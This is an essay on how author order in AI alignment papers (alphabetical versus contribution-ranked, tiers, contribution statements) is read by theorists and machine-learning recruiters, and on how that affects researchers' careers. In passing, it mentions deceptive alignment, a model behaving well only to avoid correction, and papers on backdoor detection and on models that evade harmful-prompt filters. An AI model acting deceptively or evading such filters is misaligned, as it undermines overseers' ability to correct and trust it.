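A random order can also look like a ranking. If Adams, Chen and Young draw lots, five of the six possible orders are not alphabetical, and a mathematician who misses the footnote will probably assume the first author did the most. Departures from alphabetical order can draw questions at awkward times. In Marginal Revolution's *The Tyranny of the Alphabet* (2006), an economist recalls that a tenure committee "grilled" his coauthor Helland about the order of their names. The two used alphabetical order on all their later papers.

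Finally, randomizing the order of tied authors is fair only on average. A professor with 50 joint papers will come first about as often as their coauthors. A doctoral student with three tied two-author papers has a one in eight chance of coming second on all of them, and may have to apply for jobs before later papers balance this out.

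## What alignment papers have done, and what it means for careers

### Risks from Learned Optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) examines the danger that a trained model might pursue an objective different from the one its developers trained it on. The paper lists Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant, in that order. In a PDF from June 2019, the only symbol beside a name is an asterisk on Garrabrant's, which leads to the acknowledgments. A machine-learning reader would probably have taken Hubinger for the lead author and Garrabrant for the supervisor.

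The team also posted the paper in parts on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, and stated there that the four authors other than Garrabrant contributed equally. By the third version of the PDF, from December 1, 2021, they had put asterisks on those four names, with the footnote "Alphabetical order. Equal contribution." Both PDFs have June 11, 2019, on the title page, so someone with an old copy has no obvious reason to look for a newer one.

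The order isn't obvious even with the footnote. The four names are alphabetical only if van Merwijk is filed under M, as is the Dutch custom. Many English-language indexes would file him under V, after Skalse, and a mathematician who did the same would see a non-alphabetical list and might infer a ranking.

Garrabrant is listed out of alphabetical order. Strict alphabetical order would have put him first and made the paper "Garrabrant et al.", although he is the only author without the equal-contribution mark. Neither title page describes his role. A survey of alphabetical papers would also miss this one, because his position puts the full list of five out of order.

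Other researchers' citations omit the footnote on equal contribution. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) cites "Hubinger et al., 2019" when discussing deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only to avoid correction. That citation names only one of the four equal contributors.

Ball and colleagues' own paper also relies on a footnote to explain that its six authors are listed alphabetically, from Ball to Rothblum. It is a theory paper, which proves under cryptographic assumptions that some language models would defeat any efficient filter for harmful prompts. The footnote's asterisk is on Ball's name, where machine-learning readers are used to finding an equal-contribution mark, so they have to read the footnote to learn that it means something else.

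### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has used both conventions. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked how to formalize the educated guesses mathematicians make when they can't find a proof. Their names are in alphabetical order, with no note about it on the first page. With only three names, the order could be chance, but ARC's later theory papers make that unlikely.

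Two of those papers, both by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, appeared in 2024. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, which had five authors, continued the work on educated guesses. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, which had four, studied when a defender can detect that someone has tampered with a model. Both teams used alphabetical order and said so in a footnote.

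Paul Christiano comes first on all three papers and Mark Xu comes last. A machine-learning reader who missed the footnotes would think Christiano led all three projects and Xu supervised them. The corresponding author listed on the title page, whom readers should write to, is Eric Neyman on the first 2024 paper (fourth of five authors) and Jacob Hilton on the second (second of four). The corresponding author may have taken charge of the manuscript, but didn't necessarily contribute the most.

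ARC's theorists did not adopt Bernstein's rule of citing every author by name. The abstract of the 2024 paper on heuristic estimators opens with "Christiano et al. (2022)", even though Neyman and Xu, whose names "et al." omits, also co-wrote the new paper. The backdoor paper follows the rule more closely. It cites the most closely related earlier work by all four authors' names (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir), but shortens many other lists. Both 2024 papers become "Christiano et al. (2024)", so anyone who cites them together needs an extra letter to tell them apart.

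In the same year, ARC published an experimental paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which compared ways of estimating the probability of a small language model's rare outputs, from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Gabriel Wu is listed before Jacob Hilton, so the order isn't alphabetical. The first page gives a correspondence address but doesn't explain the order. Wu had been an intern at ARC, according to ARC's 2025 blog post *Competing with sampling*, so the order appears to follow the machine-learning custom of listing the junior researcher first, though neither author says so.

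The clearest departure came in May 2026 with *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which combines proofs and experiments, as mixed safety teams are meant to do. The researchers looked for a way to calculate the average output of a neural network with random weights without running examples through it. They proved that, for wide enough networks and a small enough target error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

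The title page lists four joint first authors, in the order Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte, Michael Winer and George Robinson, followed by Jacob Hilton and Paul Christiano as joint senior authors. Alphabetical order would have put Christiano first and Wu last, and a machine-learning reader would then have taken Christiano for the lead author and Wu for the supervisor.

The title page doesn't explain the order within each group. The four joint first authors are not listed alphabetically, so a mathematician might suspect that they are ranked, even though the footnote calls them joint. A post on ARC's blog, which appears to be Hilton's account of the same research, credits Wu, Robinson, Winer, Lecomte and Christiano. It keeps Wu first but reverses the other three joint first authors, which is a small clue that the team had no strict ranking in mind.

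ARC doesn't appear to have published a policy on author order, but there is a pattern in five papers: three theory papers are alphabetical, and the two with experiments are not. In 2025, ARC reoriented its work around the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling at predicting what neural networks do, which let it check its progress with "empirical tests or formal proofs". ARC's blog post about this change doesn't discuss author order. Since one of the two papers with experiments dates from 2024, the pattern fits the kind of work better than it fits a policy change in 2025. A wish to reach machine-learning readers would also explain it.

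### What a reference list shows

Research on AI debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a weaker judge can find the truth, also draws on both fields. Its reference lists include papers that follow each convention, with no footnotes to explain the order. The list in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) includes a 2024 theory paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras and a 2026 one by Brown-Cohen, Irving, Marshall, Newman, Piliouras and Szegedy. Both are alphabetical, and six names in random order would be alphabetical only once in 720 times. The same list has a non-alphabetical 2025 paper by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, which sketches a structured argument that a system trained through debate is safe. Irving is second on the first two papers and last on the third, and a reader could learn something about his role only from his position on the third.

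*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a theory paper, is harder to classify. The reference list gives its authors as Brown-Cohen, Irving, Piliouras, Chen, Li and Xun. The full list isn't alphabetical, but the first three names are, and so are the last three. This would happen by chance one time in 36. Perhaps the team had two groups and alphabetized each, but a reference list doesn't show what the groups were.

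Readers can't tell from the short citation "Christiano et al." whether a paper lists its authors alphabetically. This form is used for ARC's three theory papers, where Christiano comes first alphabetically, and for a paper he wrote with Shlegeris and Amodei about training strong AI systems with the help of weaker ones. Alphabetical order would have put Amodei first on that paper, so Christiano's position was a choice.

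### Statements and tiers

Scherlis and Belrose (2025) took the simplest approach in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* and stated who did what. Adam Scherlis came up with the main ideas, wrote the code, ran all the experiments and did much of the writing. Nora Belrose suggested the measure of how far two networks differ in behavior, noticed a connection to data compression, proposed a late reframing that gave the paper its title, and wrote parts of the text.

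From the order of names alone, readers could have learned at most that Scherlis did more, not that Belrose supplied the framing. A theorist on a mixed team might make that sort of contribution, and a count of experiments would miss it. The two had published together in 2024 as Belrose and Scherlis. That order is alphabetical, so a reader who saw only that paper couldn't have told whether it meant anything. The 2025 paper shows that the pair do not always alphabetize.

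Their statement is two sentences long, about 75 words. It comes just before the references, so it helps only people who open the PDF. At the same length per person, a statement for a paper with 17 authors would need more than 600 words.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) has 17 authors from law, computer science and philosophy, listed in tiers. Noam Kolt and Nicholas Caputo come first, marked as lead authors, followed by Jack Boeglin and Cullen O'Keefe as core contributors. The other 13 are in alphabetical order, from Bommasani to Zittrain. The title page doesn't mention the alphabetical order, but it is almost certainly deliberate, because 13 names would fall into that order by chance only about once in six billion times.

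The footnote also asks readers to cite the paper as "Kolt, Caputo, et al.", an unusually direct attempt to keep the second lead author visible. But citation software that follows a format like ICML's will print "Kolt et al." unless someone overrides it.

Tiers have two weaknesses. They rank people without describing their work, so a reader learns that Boeglin was a core contributor but not what he contributed. They also leave the end of the list ambiguous. Jonathan Zittrain is last because his surname starts with Z, but readers could mistake him for the supervisor. A team could prevent this by adding "remaining authors in alphabetical order" to its existing footnote.

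Author tiers and a written statement of contributions work well together for a mixed safety team, because a machine-learning reader can see from the tiers who led the work, while a theorist can check the statement to find out who proved the theorem.

### Applying to the other field

How much author order matters for careers depends on how employers and admissions committees read author lists, and there seems to be no direct evidence on that for AI safety. It isn't known how many safety jobs, fellowships or doctoral programs ask for first-author papers, how they treat alphabetical author lists, or what authorship policies safety training programs have. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC invites anyone excited by the research to apply and doesn't mention publication records. Nothing in the papers above shows that a particular author gained or lost a post because of name order.

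An invented case can at least show the size of the possible distortion. Suppose three theorists have each written six alphabetical papers, every one with two coauthors, and that everyone always contributes equally. Adams has a surname that comes before 99% of others, Miller is exactly in the middle, and Young comes after 95%. If their coauthors' surnames are a random sample, they can expect these positions:

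| Theorist | Papers listed first | Papers listed in the middle | Papers listed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Miller | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Young | 0.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

Suppose all three apply for a job at an AI company, and the recruiter counts first-author papers. Adams has about six, Miller has one or two, and Young has none. Requiring even one first-author paper would exclude Young simply because of their surname.

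A recruiter who looks at every position would do only slightly better. Such a recruiter might give the first author 60% of the credit for a paper, the middle author 10% and the last author 30%. Each theorist deserves credit for two papers (a third of six), but Adams would get 3.5, while Miller and Young would each get about 1.7. Young does no worse than Miller because the recruiter assumes the last author is the supervisor.

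That protection works only for someone who could plausibly have been the supervisor. If Young is a doctoral student, the recruiter may realize that Young didn't supervise the work and treat last place like a place in the middle. Young's credit then falls to 0.6, less than a third of the fair amount and about a sixth of what Adams gets. A professor with the same surname and the same papers might lose very little. The misreading therefore probably does the most harm to junior theorists with late surnames, who also have the fewest other papers to correct it.

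An experimenter who applies for a theory post can lose credit for leading projects. Chen, for example, has been first author on six three-author machine-learning papers, which the recruiter's weights count as 3.6 papers of credit. A theorist who ignores name order would split the credit evenly and count them as 2. People who mostly help on projects gain from the same change of readers, since an experimenter who was the middle author on all six would rise from 0.6 to 2.

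Theorists don't have to be that naive, though, because they can tell that a list out of alphabetical order follows some other rule. This helps experimenters whose surnames come late in the alphabet. When an experimenter called Young leads a three-author paper, the list is almost never alphabetical, so a theorist can see that Young was deliberately put first. If Adams leads instead, the other two names will be in order about half the time, and those papers will look like ordinary theory papers, on which first place doesn't indicate a larger contribution.

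An experimenter probably also finds it easier to move to a theory job than a theorist does to move to a company, because theory committees can consider letters, talks and questions at a blackboard, while a company recruiter with hundreds of applications may have only the publication list. This is a guess about how the two kinds of employer behave, and the opposite could easily be true at a company that sets its own research tests.

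Papers that mix theory and experiments make the choice harder, because each author may want to show the same paper to a different audience. If Young proves the theorem, Chen runs the experiments and the team lists authors alphabetically, Chen comes first, which helps in machine learning. Young comes last, but that does no harm among theorists. This order suits both of them as long as neither changes field. The list would look the same if the team ordered authors by contribution and put Chen first.

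If Young comes first instead, readers in both fields can see that the order was deliberate. An equal-contribution mark would then let Chen claim joint first authorship when applying for machine-learning jobs. Putting the later surname first and marking the tie has an advantage for two equal contributors who expect to apply to machine-learning employers, since theorists won't mistake that order for alphabetical. As with random order, theorists who miss the mark may take the order for a ranking.

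Applicants can also correct misreadings of author order themselves. Young can write "authors in alphabetical order" beside the relevant entries in a publication list, and add a sentence on what each theorem needed and who supplied it. Chen can mark joint first authorships that Google Scholar leaves out. Coauthors from the other field can help too. For example, an experimenter can write a letter to a machine-learning employer explaining Young's contribution in terms the employer already uses. Such contacts are part of the career capital a mixed team provides, regardless of author order.
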